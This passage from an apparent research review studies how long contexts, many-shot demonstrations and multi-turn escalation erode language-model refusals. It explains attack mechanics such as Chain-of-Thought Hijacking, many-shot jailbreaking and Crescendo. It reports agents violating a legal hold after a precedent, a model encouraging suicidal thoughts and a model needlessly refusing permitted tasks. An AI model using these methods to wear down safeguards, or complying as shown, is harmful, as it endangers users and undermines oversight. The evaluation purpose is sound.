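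Chat models have trouble finding sparse harmful text when explicitly asked to. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had to list, by number, the toxic, offensive or hateful sentences in a long input. When the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones, up to a total of 200, the models missed more of the harmful sentences and wrongly listed more harmless ones. Yet the proportion of sentences they listed stayed close to the true proportion of harmful ones.

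The models thus seemed to detect roughly how much harmful text was present but lose track of where it was. This decline may not be specific to harm, because keeping track of a long numbered list is difficult whatever the sentences are about, and the experiment had no comparison task, such as finding the sentences about sport. The main tests also covered only 600 to 6,000 tokens, far less than a long agent log.

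### The refusal signal during long reasoning

Reasoning models provide more direct evidence on refusal. They write out intermediate steps before they answer, which lengthens their own context. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses internal measurements to explain an attack that weakens refusal with long harmless reasoning. The work was mainly on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 40 layers.

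They first located the model's refusal direction by comparing its average activations on harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction raised the attack success rate on plain harmful instructions from 11% to 91%. Adding it reduced compliance with harmless instructions from 94% to 1%. The direction therefore affects whether the model refuses.

Zhao and colleagues then placed the same puzzle before harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests in a well-known jailbreak template. They had the model generate up to 47,000 tokens of reasoning about the puzzle, then cut tokens from the middle to make shorter versions, down to 1,000 tokens. At the last token of each version, they measured how strongly the activations pointed along the refusal direction. For both kinds of harmful request, this signal weakened as the reasoning got longer, especially in the later layers, while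 for harmless requests it barely changed. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar but less pronounced pattern between 1,000 and 8,000 tokens.

The researchers cut from the middle of the reasoning, so its start and end stayed similar across lengths, which isolates the effect of length fairly well. But they measured the signal at the end of the puzzle reasoning, before the model had begun to reason about the request itself, and the signal might recover once it does. They also do not give refusal rates for the six lengths.

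They did measure behaviour in a pilot study of another model, s1-32B. It complied with 27% of 100 harmful instructions when they cut its reasoning short, 51% when it reasoned as usual, and 80% when the prompt encouraged longer reasoning. The trend is consistent with a weakening refusal signal, although the changed prompt may have contributed to the 80% figure.

The attention measurements cover a much narrower range, from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens of reasoning. Over that range, Zhao and colleagues found that the ratio of attention on the harmful instruction to attention on the puzzle's text in the prompt fell from 0.190 to 0.158. They interpret the fall as dilution. But in any one head with fixed scores, extra reasoning would reduce the weight on both pieces of text by the same proportion, so the ratio would not change. The scores must have shifted, perhaps because a model working on a puzzle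 attends more to the puzzle. The subject of the reasoning may therefore matter as well as its length, and reasoning about something closer to the request might have a different effect.

Zhao and colleagues also switched off six of the heads in which relative attention to the harmful instruction had fallen most as the reasoning got longer. This weakened the refusal signal more than switching off six random heads did. The result connects those heads to refusal, but switching off a head is a much cruder change than adding text.

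Compressing a long context would reduce the number of tokens but might not preserve the signal to refuse. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) argues that compression may itself weaken refusal-related directions because it focuses on reconstructing the text's meaning.

### When one distractor is enough

The one-head formula gives all filler the same score. In real text, scores vary, and a single high-scoring passage may take most of the attention. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, analysed this possibility for fact retrieval, where a model has to find one decisive piece of evidence among N distractors. They assume that the distractors' scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and that the evidence has a maximum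 score. The model's accuracy then satisfies

accuracy ≤ a + (1 − a) × Φ(b/σ)^N

where a is the accuracy without usable evidence and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold b is the distractor score above which the evidence gets too little attention for the model to use it. It rises with the evidence's own maximum score.

If a is 0 and b is three standard deviations, the upper limit on accuracy is 87% with 100 distractors and 26% with 1,000. Raising b to four standard deviations increases the limit with 1,000 distractors to 97%. To maintain a given accuracy, b has to grow roughly as σ√(2 ln N), slowly but without limit. N counts only distractors that compete with the evidence, so a long context with few of them may reduce accuracy only slightly.

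Ghaffari and colleagues tested the theory's assumptions on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B with 20, 50 and 100 distractor sentences. The scores had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and at 100 sentences they were not independent in either model. They still consider the theory useful for estimating orders of magnitude, because the highest scores in Llama averaged 93% to 97% of √(2 ln N).

That agreement is weaker than it looks. The expression √(2 ln N) is an approximation for very large N. For 100 distractors it gives 3.0, but the expected maximum of 100 independent normal draws is about 2.5. Llama's average maximum was 2.96, so its extreme scores were higher than the assumptions imply. The researchers also measured attention summed over whole sentences, which is only a proxy for the scores in the theorem.

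The behavioural results support the distinction between length and competition. Gemma-3-4B found a secret code among up to 400 sentences of generic filler (about 5,400 tokens) without error. With 50 distractors, its accuracy fell to 67% when one of them was a decoy and to 33% when two were. However, the decoys repeated the true sentence with a different number. If nothing else marked the right answer, a model that guessed would be correct 50% of the time with one decoy and 33% with two, so the drop in accuracy may have little to do with attention.

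A fairer comparison used 300 records, about 20,000 tokens, and asked about one named character. Claude Sonnet 4 answered 100% of the questions correctly when the other records were unrelated, and 88.9% when they had the same format but described other characters. GPT-4.1 fell from 100% to 96.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. About a third of the calls to Claude failed for technical reasons, so its result needs replication. These experiments tested how well models find facts and included no harmful requests. They make it plausible that a small amount of competing text can matter more than a large amount of neutral text, but nobody has yet shown this for refusal with the same method.

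### What a benign-length test can detect

A model processes text with the same attention heads whether the text is there incidentally or an attacker chose it. If harmless logs weaken a model's refusals by diluting the signal to refuse, an attacker can get the same effect by adding harmless text. A failure of this kind in a benign test therefore also suggests that the model is vulnerable to attack.

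A good result is less informative because the filler may have drawn little attention. In the one-head formula, greater length can partly compensate. Filler with score f has the same effect as e^f times as much neutral filler, so a million neutral tokens would have at least as much effect as 32,000 tokens with a score of up to about 3.4. In practice, testers do not know these scores, and a model may perform so poorly at a million tokens that its refusals mean little. The longest benign tests are still worth running, but they cannot show the most that better-chosen filler could do.

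The arrangement of the context also determines which weaknesses a test can find. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, the harmless reasoning came after the request, so a test that puts old logs before the request would not reproduce it. Testers could instead have the model work on a long harmless task between reading the request and answering it. They could also vary the lengths of the harmful text and the filler separately, as *LongGuard* did by repeating the unsafe passage.

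Tests should similarly vary the position of the unsafe text, because the results so far conflict. The guardrails usually did best when the unsafe part of a prompt was at either end, while Llama-3-8B was worst at finding harmful sentences in the last third of its input. A test that always adds a one-line request to the end of a log covers only one of these positions.

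## Demonstrations of compliance in the context

Neutral filler can weaken refusal by drawing attention away from a harmful request. Examples of an assistant answering harmful requests can also weaken it, by indicating what kind of assistant the model is supposed to be. Language models can pick up a task from examples in their input without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. For instance, a model that reads several English words followed by their French translations will usually translate the next word. Many-shot jailbreaking uses this ability by putting many examples, called shots, in the prompt. Each shot pairs a harmful question with an assistant's answer, so continuing the pattern means answering the next harmful question.

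### Hundreds of staged answers

In its 2024 paper on the attack, Anthropic presented the shots as an invented dialogue, followed by the real request. Other researchers had tried this with a few shots in 2023, and longer context windows made hundreds possible. With Claude 2.0, the attack failed at five shots and worked consistently at 256, on requests involving violence, deception, discrimination and regulated goods. The rate of harmful answers was still rising at nearly 70,000 tokens, the longest context in that test.

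The paper also compared Claude 2.0 with GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B. About 128 shots were enough for all five models to adopt the undesired behaviour. However, this comparison used yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits such as psychopathy. Answering "yes" to such a question is much less serious than giving instructions for a weapon, so the comparison is weaker evidence about refusal than the tests on Claude 2.0.

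Shots could work without matching the topic of the real request if they covered many other topics. For requests about deception, a mixture of every topic except deception worked as well as shots about deception, while shots about discrimination alone had no effect. Most of the other topics showed the same pattern. Varied examples seem to teach the model that the assistant complies in general, while examples on one subject seem to teach something narrower.

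### A power law in the number of shots

A success rate reveals little while an attack almost always fails. Anthropic therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to particular harmful answers, which can rise long before the model gives one. With n shots, the average followed a power law:

average of −log P = C × n^(−a) + K

Here *P* is the probability of the harmful answer, *C* sets the starting height of the curve, *a* sets how fast it falls, and *K* is the level it approaches with unlimited shots. If *K* is 0, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Its intercept depends on *C* and its slope on *a*.

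If C is 10, a is 0.5 and K is 0, a typical harmful answer has a probability of about 0.005% after one shot, 8% after 16 and 54% after 256. Every additional shot raises this probability, although a tester who counts harmful answers may not find any after only a few shots.

In-context learning followed similar power laws on harmless tasks, including trivia and common-sense questions. Anthropic took this as some evidence that the attack relies on the same mechanisms as ordinary in-context learning. If so, the attack would be hard to prevent without making models worse at learning from useful examples. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had steeper slopes, so they needed fewer shots.

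Safety training changed the intercept but left the slope mostly unchanged. Both supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, made harmful answers less probable when the prompt contained no shots. Additional shots still raised the probability about as quickly as before. In the example above, doubling C raises the number of shots needed for a 54% probability from 256 to 1,024, while halving a raises it to 65,536. At 100 tokens per shot, 1,024 shots take about 100,000 tokens, which fit in many current context windows, and 65,536 shots take more than 6 million.

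Training on the attack itself also raised the intercept but barely changed the slope. Anthropic trained models to respond harmlessly to attacks of up to ten shots and tested the supervised versions on up to 30. These runs do not show what training on hundreds of shots would do, and Anthropic left open the possibility that a different kind of training would work better.

### Demonstrations as evidence

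One explanation for these results comes from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change the odds between two hypotheses. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, each of which starts with a weight. Prompt text that is more probable under the ill-behaved component raises that component's weight, so the model becomes more likely to continue in the same way.

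Applied to refusal, the two hypotheses are that the assistant in the context complies with harmful requests and that it refuses them. If every shot is equally informative,

odds of a compliant assistant after n shots = prior odds × L^n

The likelihood ratio L is the probability of a shot if the assistant is compliant, divided by its probability if the assistant is not. The table starts from prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 and gives the resulting probability that the assistant is compliant.

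| Number of shots or passages | L = 2 | L = 1.1 | L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.0007% | 0.0001% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 0.002% | 0.0001% |
| 200 | Over 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.0001% |

With a ratio of 2, the odds are about even after 20 shots, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. Text with a ratio of 1 is equally probable under both hypotheses, so it doesn't change the odds, however long it is. If training makes a compliant assistant 1,000 times less probable at the start, an attacker needs only ten more shots. A refusal is evidence in the other direction, and one with a ratio of 1/2 cancels one shot. Wolf and colleagues derive a similar result for conversations, where the model's well-behaved replies become part of the context and the user needs more text to outweigh them.

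Their main theorem is that if the ill-behaved component has any weight, some prompt will bring out its behaviour. The prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by that weight. The theorem assumes that the model is such a mixture, that the components are distinct enough, and that the prompt can be as long as necessary.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so the researchers trained a copy to show an undesired behaviour and used it in place of the ill-behaved component. Text from this copy changed the chat model's behaviour after about three sentences, close to the theory's estimate. The undesired behaviours were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which may take less prompting to produce than compliance with a dangerous request.

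Wolf and colleagues also estimated that the two kinds of behaviour were about five times as distinct in the chat model as in the version without safety training. In the example's terms, training may lower the prior odds but raise L, which would make bad behaviour rarer without examples and easier to evoke with them. They leave this as a conjecture, and Anthropic's finding that training hardly changed the slope does not clearly support it.

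In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used Bayes' rule to derive a curve with separate parameters for the prior and for how much the model learns from each shot. They fitted it to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Tuning lowered the prior for harmful behaviour, but with enough shots the tuned model was still very likely to produce it. This agrees with Anthropic's result, in which training moved the intercept. In small models that Arora and colleagues trained on artificial data, light tuning mostly changed the prior, while heavier tuning also changed what the models knew about each task, so more extensive safety training might do more than delay the attack.

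A good fit does not prove that language models apply Bayes' rule. On seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian curve fitted about as well as three others, including Anthropic's power law. The Bayesian curve predicted better in the small models. When Arora and colleagues fitted each curve to the first 5% of the shots, it predicted the rest with an average error of 4.9%, against 6.2% for the power law.

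### Why the measured curves are flatter

The simple model with a constant L does not produce a power law. With L = 2, −log P falls by a steady 0.69 per shot at first, then roughly halves with each extra shot once the odds have passed even. A power law falls fastest at the very beginning, and in the power-law example, halving −log P requires four times as many shots.

One likely reason is that later shots add less evidence. After 100 staged answers, one more tells the model little that it could not have inferred already. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, include this effect by making the log odds grow with a power of the number of shots:

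log odds after n shots = b + g × n^k

where b is the prior log odds, g is the strength of the evidence, and k is less than 1. If k is 0.5 and the first shot has a ratio of 2, reaching even odds from 1 in 1,000,000 takes about 400 shots instead of 20. The researchers fitted this model to Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions about five personas, three of them harmful. Its predictions for conditions that they had left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities. But they chose k to be below 1 because earlier studies had found power laws, so the fit does not explain why later shots count for less. The formula is also only an approximation to a power law.

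Evidence per shot can also shrink so fast that the attack never succeeds. If the log of the nth shot's likelihood ratio fell as 1/n², starting from a ratio of 2, even unlimited shots would multiply the odds by only about 3. Wolf and colleagues note that their theorem can still hold when the evidence from each sentence shrinks as a power of the prompt's length, but the decline has to be slow enough for the total to grow without limit.

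Averaging over requests may also explain the smooth curve. Suppose L is 2 for half of a set of requests and 1.1 for the other half. The average probability of compliance would reach about 50% by 30 shots, stay near 50% at 100, and approach 100% only around 200. With many more values of L, the average would rise smoothly and slowly even if each request had a sharp transition. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a paper about attacks that try many variations of a prompt, notes that averaging over different individual success rates is known to produce power laws. That result concerns repeated attempts, so it applies to shots only by analogy. Anthropic also derived power laws from two simple attention mechanisms. We therefore cannot tell from the shape of the curve alone which explanation is correct.

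### What neutral filler leaves unmeasured

On the Bayesian account, a model's response to demonstrations depends on its prior odds of complying and on L, the factor by which each demonstration multiplies those odds. Neutral filler leaves the odds unchanged, so a test with such filler gives no information about L. Two models with prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 would both keep refusing after any number of build logs. If L is 2 for one and 1.1 for the other, the first would reach even odds after 20 demonstrations and the second after 145.

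The test also indicates the prior only roughly. A model with prior odds of 1 to 1,000 would comply with about one harmful request in 1,000, which a test of a few hundred requests would probably miss. With L = 2, it would reach even odds of complying after ten shots. Models with perfect results on 300 requests could therefore differ widely in how well they resist demonstrations.

Real filler may not have a ratio of exactly 1. Kim and colleagues found that harmless shots worked as well as harmful ones, so testers cannot assume that a long question-and-answer session has no effect just because its content is harmless. Ordinary text can also affect a model's behavior in ways that the Bayesian account leaves out, such as diluting the harmful request.

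Dilution and demonstrations might also strengthen each other. Bigelow and colleagues shifted Llama's internal activations towards a persona and found that the model then needed fewer demonstrations to adopt it, as if the shift had raised the prior odds. Zhao and colleagues found that long harmless reasoning weakened the internal refusal signal. If that weakening acts like a change in the prior, a model that still refuses after neutral text may need fewer demonstrations to comply. Researchers could test this by putting the same few demonstrations after different lengths of neutral text and measuring how the probability of compliance changes.

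### The same text as behaviour or as evidence

Most of these experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models for a related effect called emergent misalignment, in which a few bad examples on one subject change a model's answers to unrelated questions. They presented sets of eight harmful answers, such as reckless financial advice, either as an assistant's earlier answers or as documents to consult, and then asked questions on other subjects.

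Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned replies about 30 percentage points more often with staged answers than with documents, for both financial and sports advice. With documents, the rate stayed below 1%. Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. In Gemini, the financial effect was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened with more, as refusals increased. This decline contrasts with a power law that keeps rising with the number of shots, so curves from older models may not describe newer ones. However, Liu and colleagues did not measure compliance with harmful requests, and the result does not show that the three unaffected models resist many-shot jailbreaking.

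Gemini's share of misaligned replies depended heavily on whether the context encouraged the model to continue the behaviour. The table gives this share after the same harmful financial advice.

| Form of the harmful advice | No request to continue | Request to continue in the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% | 52.3% |
| Documents | 0% | 68.0% |

When Liu and colleagues used safe advice of the same length, the request to continue produced no misaligned replies, so the harmful content and the request were both necessary. In Bayesian terms, a document written by somebody else is little evidence about the assistant, but a request to continue it makes it relevant. The researchers point out that ordinary instruction following would produce the same pattern, since a model that obeys a request to imitate harmful text will write harmful text.

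The source of the text also mattered for some models. When asked to continue, Gemini followed harmful advice about equally often whether it appeared in the assistant's earlier messages or in tool output. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned replies 35.2% of the time after harmful financial advice in assistant messages, but less than 2% of the time after the same advice in tool output. A tester who supplies an old conversation as a tool result could therefore miss a weakness that would appear if the model received the conversation as its own history.

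### Demonstrations that nobody planted

A moderation archive contains many harmful exchanges, but the results for documents suggest that it may have little effect if the model only has to consult it. The effect can be larger when the model is given a different task. In a retrieval test by Liu and colleagues, 26% of the passages retrieved for finance and 46% of those for sports were harmful. When the model treated the passages as evidence, it gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the finance questions and 2.6% of the sports questions. When it was asked to continue in the same way, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%.

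A moderator could make such a request for a legitimate reason, such as getting more samples in the archive's style to train a spam filter. The archive and the request would then contain the same two ingredients as the experiment, although nobody chose either to weaken the model's safety. A test in which the model only summarises the archive would not show the effect. Anthropic's results on topics suggest that an archive about one kind of harm may affect requests about other harms less than a varied archive would.

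An agent's history resembles a staged dialogue more than an archive does, because it records the agent's own actions. Rodríguez Salgado found that several recent models continued a sequence of unsafe actions once they were told in one sentence to be consistent, and *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* found that stored records of harmful tasks made later attacks more successful. In both experiments, the history already contained harmful behaviour.

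Even a history of correct decisions can lead an agent to violate a policy. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested small models that decide whether to carry out requests on a user's private data. In one task, the agent went through ten files and could delete each one, skip it or ask the user. The seventh file was under an active legal hold, so the agent was not supposed to delete it. The third was either an ordinary file or one whose legal hold had been lifted, and deleting it was correct in both cases.

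The researchers compared the two otherwise identical versions in 13 open models. They also used tasks about refunds and software packages. For four of the models, the table gives the share of sessions in which the agent wrongly acted on the restricted item.

| Model | After an ordinary item | After an item with a lifted restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 5.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.0% | 30.2% |
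| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.5% | 23.4% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0% | 0.3% |

Violations increased in all 13 models, although the increases in Seed-OSS-36B and Gemma-4-E4B could be due to chance. The published comparison uses the settings that produced the largest effect in each model, so typical effects may be smaller.

To find out why this happened, Tian and colleagues edited the agents' histories. When they changed the earlier deletion to a skip, the agents became more likely to skip the restricted item too. The same change to an ordinary item had only about a fifth of the effect. Writing each item's status next to it removed at least 87% of the effect in every model. The agents seem to have copied their earlier decision instead of checking the new item. Most of the models asked for a verdict first described the restricted item as allowed, so they apparently misjudged it rather than knowingly breaking the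 rule.

In this experiment, one precedent was enough and three more added little, whereas many-shot jailbreaking of Claude 2.0 took far more than five shots. Also unlike in many-shot jailbreaking, the sessions were short, and the agents had to infer a restriction that the task prompt did not state. A model that makes this mistake might still refuse an openly harmful request. Still, the experiment shows that the earlier decisions in a log can matter much more than its length.

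The task determined the order of the items, and nobody chose it to cause a violation, so a longer session of this kind would count as a benign long context. An attacker who controlled the order could place a suitable precedent before a restricted item. A benign test could reveal the weakness only if its logs happened to include a similar case that the agent had correctly allowed. Testers could search real sessions for such cases and replay those sessions with the earlier item replaced by an ordinary one. Adding another 100,000 tokens of routine work would not make up for leaving those cases out.

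## Conversations that escalate over many turns

In a conversation, the user can read each of the model's answers before writing the next message, whereas a log or a staged dialogue is complete before the harmful request arrives. In 2024, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan described Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless questions and gradually builds on the model's answers until the model writes something it would have refused if asked directly.

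### What a conversation adds to a document

In a conversation, the model's earlier replies stay in context, including any in which it partly complied. On the Bayesian account, such a reply is evidence that the assistant is compliant, much as a staged demonstration is. The user can also adapt to each answer, for instance by rewording a refused request. Each turn is also another attempt, so a model that complies with a small share of requests at random will probably comply eventually, even if the earlier turns have no effect on it.

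A test that compares only the beginning and the end of a conversation mixes these effects. Each needs its own control.

| Effect | Control |
|---|---|
| Accumulated history | Make the same final request after a harmless conversation of equal length |
| Reactions to the answers | Have the user send the same number of messages without seeing the replies |
| Repeated attempts | Make the same number of requests in fresh conversations with no history |

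A narrower control for conversation history removes only the model's earlier replies and keeps the user's messages. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) made such a comparison on 48 harmless reasoning tasks per model. In 34 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded only without its earlier replies, and in five it succeeded only with them. A model's own replies can therefore make it less capable later in the conversation. In a safety test, this could hide some of the effect of earlier concessions, because a model that agrees to a harmful request may then fail to carry it out.

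The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply rises with the number of turns even if the model's behaviour never changes, because each turn is another chance for one. Repeated attempts alone cannot explain a rise in the share of unsafe replies measured separately at each turn.

### Fifty replies to a persistent user

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured safety turn by turn. One copy of a language model played a persistent user with a fixed harmful goal, and another copy played the assistant. The researchers used three open models and two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. The guardrail Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

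The researchers counted a conversation's depth in messages after the opening request, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. In the short experiment, each side wrote two alternative messages on each of its turns, so each opening request grew into a tree of 2,048 conversations by depth 11. They built ten trees for each model and request. In the long experiment, they followed 2,500 unbranched conversations to depth 101 for each model and request. The table gives the share of safe replies.

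| Model | Opening request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

In a single Llama tree for the medical request, the safe share fell from nearly 100% to about 45% by depth 11, close to the ten-tree average of 43%. Averaged over the six rows, the safe share fell by about 9 percentage points per reply between the first and sixth replies, but by only about 0.4 points per reply over the next 45.

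The first-reply figures are less certain than the later ones because they are based on only 20 replies, two from each of ten trees. A model that is safe 86% of the time would still give 20 safe replies out of 20 about one time in twenty. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the falls.

These are rates per reply, so repeated attempts alone cannot explain the falls either. That leaves the conversation history and the user's reactions as possible explanations. The change of author may also have contributed, since a person wrote the opening request and a model wrote every later user message.

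To check whether the user had simply become more aggressive, Salmani and Lewis also had the guardrail label the user's messages. The share labeled safe generally rose, and it stayed near or above half for much of the conversation after depths of 30 to 40, while the assistant's replies continued to become less safe. The researchers see this as consistent with an effect of conversation history, but caution that it does not show that accumulated context is the only cause, because a message that looks safe may still pursue the harmful goal indirectly. For example, a user who asks only for more detail may be asking for more of something harmful.

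The experiment did not include harmless conversations of equal length or requests made in new conversations. Either would have been a small addition. The researchers could have put the opening request after 50 harmless exchanges, or rewritten the user's later messages to make sense alone and sent them to an assistant with no history.

Using a single judge adds some uncertainty to the measured decline. Salmani and Lewis note that a hostile conversation may influence how a judge scores the replies in it, which could exaggerate the decline. But Chen and colleagues found that guardrails miss more unsafe text in long inputs, which could make the decline look smaller than it is.

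### Whether a conversation beats repeated attempts

Comparisons between attacks often don't control for the number of attempts. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *MT-JailBench* that the reported success of multi-turn attacks depends partly on the judge and on how many turns and retries the attacker gets. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that conversations expose more weaknesses than single prompts when each gets one attempt, but its conversations can each contain six user messages.

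*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools over many turns, provides a better test of the effect of the user's reactions. It compares an adversarial user who responds to the agent's answers with one who cannot see them. The table gives the share of trajectories in which the agent did something its policy prohibited.

| Model | One turn | Full length, user cannot see answers | Full length, user reacts |
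|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 11% | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12% | 25% | 41% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18% | 37% | 58% |
| Average of 13 models | 6% | 12% | 22% |

The average failure rate nearly doubled when the user could see the model's answers and react to them. The user who could not see the answers also had a full-length conversation, so the comparison is a fairly good test of the effect of reacting. However, that user may also have sent messages that didn't fit the conversation, so some of the gap may come from incoherent messages rather than the inability to adapt a strategy.

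The rise from 6% to 12% is harder to interpret because it reflects both accumulated history and additional attempts. Many of the attacks also begin with a legitimate-looking task, so a test that stops after one turn may end before the user has asked for anything prohibited. To separate the effects of history and extra attempts, testers would need a version that starts a fresh conversation for every request.

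Asif and colleagues also matched their adversarial trajectories with "safe twins", similar tasks that the policy permits. GPT-5.6 Sol acted unsafely in 2% of the adversarial trajectories and completed 95% of the twins. Claude Opus 4.6 acted unsafely in a similar 4%, but it completed only 74% of the twins and needlessly refused 16%. Testing with the adversarial trajectories alone would have missed this excessive caution.

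The researchers scored the harmless twin of each conversation only for completion and needless refusal, so there is no refusal rate for prohibited requests that follow a long harmless conversation. Testers could create this control by adding one prohibited request to the end of each twin.

### How one earlier exchange changes the next answer

Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, used a very short version of that control. Jordan gave nine commercial models 60 requests for a negative opinion about a real institution, such as which institution in a given class deserves a particular accusation. The models received each request alone, after a harmless factual question on the same topic, after refusing an exaggerated version of the request, or after refusing an unrelated one.

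The harmless exchange lowered compliance in all nine models, by 18 percentage points in a pooled estimate. Earlier refusals had mixed effects. Claude Opus 5 complied 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% after refusing the exaggerated version, and three other Anthropic models also became more compliant. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 became less compliant.

The apparent effect of an earlier refusal on Haiku depends on the control. The model complied with 29.8% of requests made directly, 0.3% of those made after a harmless exchange with the same number of turns, and 13.8% of those made after it had refused the exaggerated version. The earlier refusal therefore seems to make the model more cautious when the control is the direct request, but less cautious when the control is the harmless exchange.

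These results may not extend to dangerous instructions. When Jordan repeated the test with requests that six of the models had sometimes refused in public benchmarks, none of the six became significantly more compliant after the earlier refusal, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. The experiment also used only one earlier exchange, so it is weak evidence about conversations with fifty. But it is evidence against the idea that any additional turn makes a model more likely to comply.

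### Internal representations over turns

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) studied how conversation history affects the internal activations of two versions of Llama-3-8B, one with extra training against jailbreaks. They first trained a probe, a small classifier that reads these activations, to distinguish harmful from harmless answers in single exchanges. The probe was more than 99% accurate on new examples.

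They then took five successful Crescendo conversations and fed each one's final, harmful answer back to the models with different amounts of the preceding conversation. As they included more turns, the probe tended to label fewer of the answer's tokens harmful. The largest drop usually came from adding one earlier exchange. Since the answer's wording stayed the same, the change must come from what preceded it.

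Two further tests bear on the role of the model's own concessions:

- The researchers put the entire history into one user message, so that the model's earlier answers no longer appeared as its own. The probe's results were nearly identical.
- They blocked the final answer's access to the earlier replies but left the user's messages visible. The probe labelled more of the answer harmful in some conversations and changed little in others.

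In these small models, the content of the history mattered more than who appeared to have written it, and the user's messages alone sometimes produced most of the effect. Liu and colleagues found that the apparent source did matter for some newer models, so the result may not generalise.

The experiment also lacks a control group of harmless conversations. A probe trained only on single exchanges might label any answer differently after several turns, even if the conversation was about gardening. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may pick up something other than the model's own representation of harm. They studied only successful attacks. Applying the same measurement to failed attacks and ordinary conversations would show whether the shift predicts compliance.

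### Users who wear down safeguards unintentionally

People also have long conversations about sensitive subjects without trying to defeat a safeguard. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In the company's example, the model correctly points to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, gives an answer that violates its safeguards. OpenAI published no failure rates with this statement.

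A week later, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. It later claimed that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports further gains in internal tests of long single conversations. Safe responses improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI does not give starting rates or say whether these figures are relative. A safe-response rate of 95% cannot rise by 50%, so the newer figure probably comes from a harder test. All of these figures come from the developer, and outsiders cannot check them without the test conversations.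 OpenAI also introduced short safety notes that carry relevant warnings from one conversation to another.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence on ordinary conversations. They recorded the activations of three open models playing hundreds of characters and compared them with the same models' activations in their default role. The difference gives a direction, the Assistant Axis, that measures how far a model has moved from its usual persona.

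The researchers next had other language models play users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns for each. None of the simulated users tried to jailbreak the models. The models stayed close to their default persona in coding and writing conversations but drifted much further from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In a separate case study with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

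Length does not seem to be the main cause of this drift. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from its previous reply. If each emotional message pushed the model further from its current position, the message should predict how far the model moves. Earlier turns may still matter indirectly, since they influence the user's latest message.

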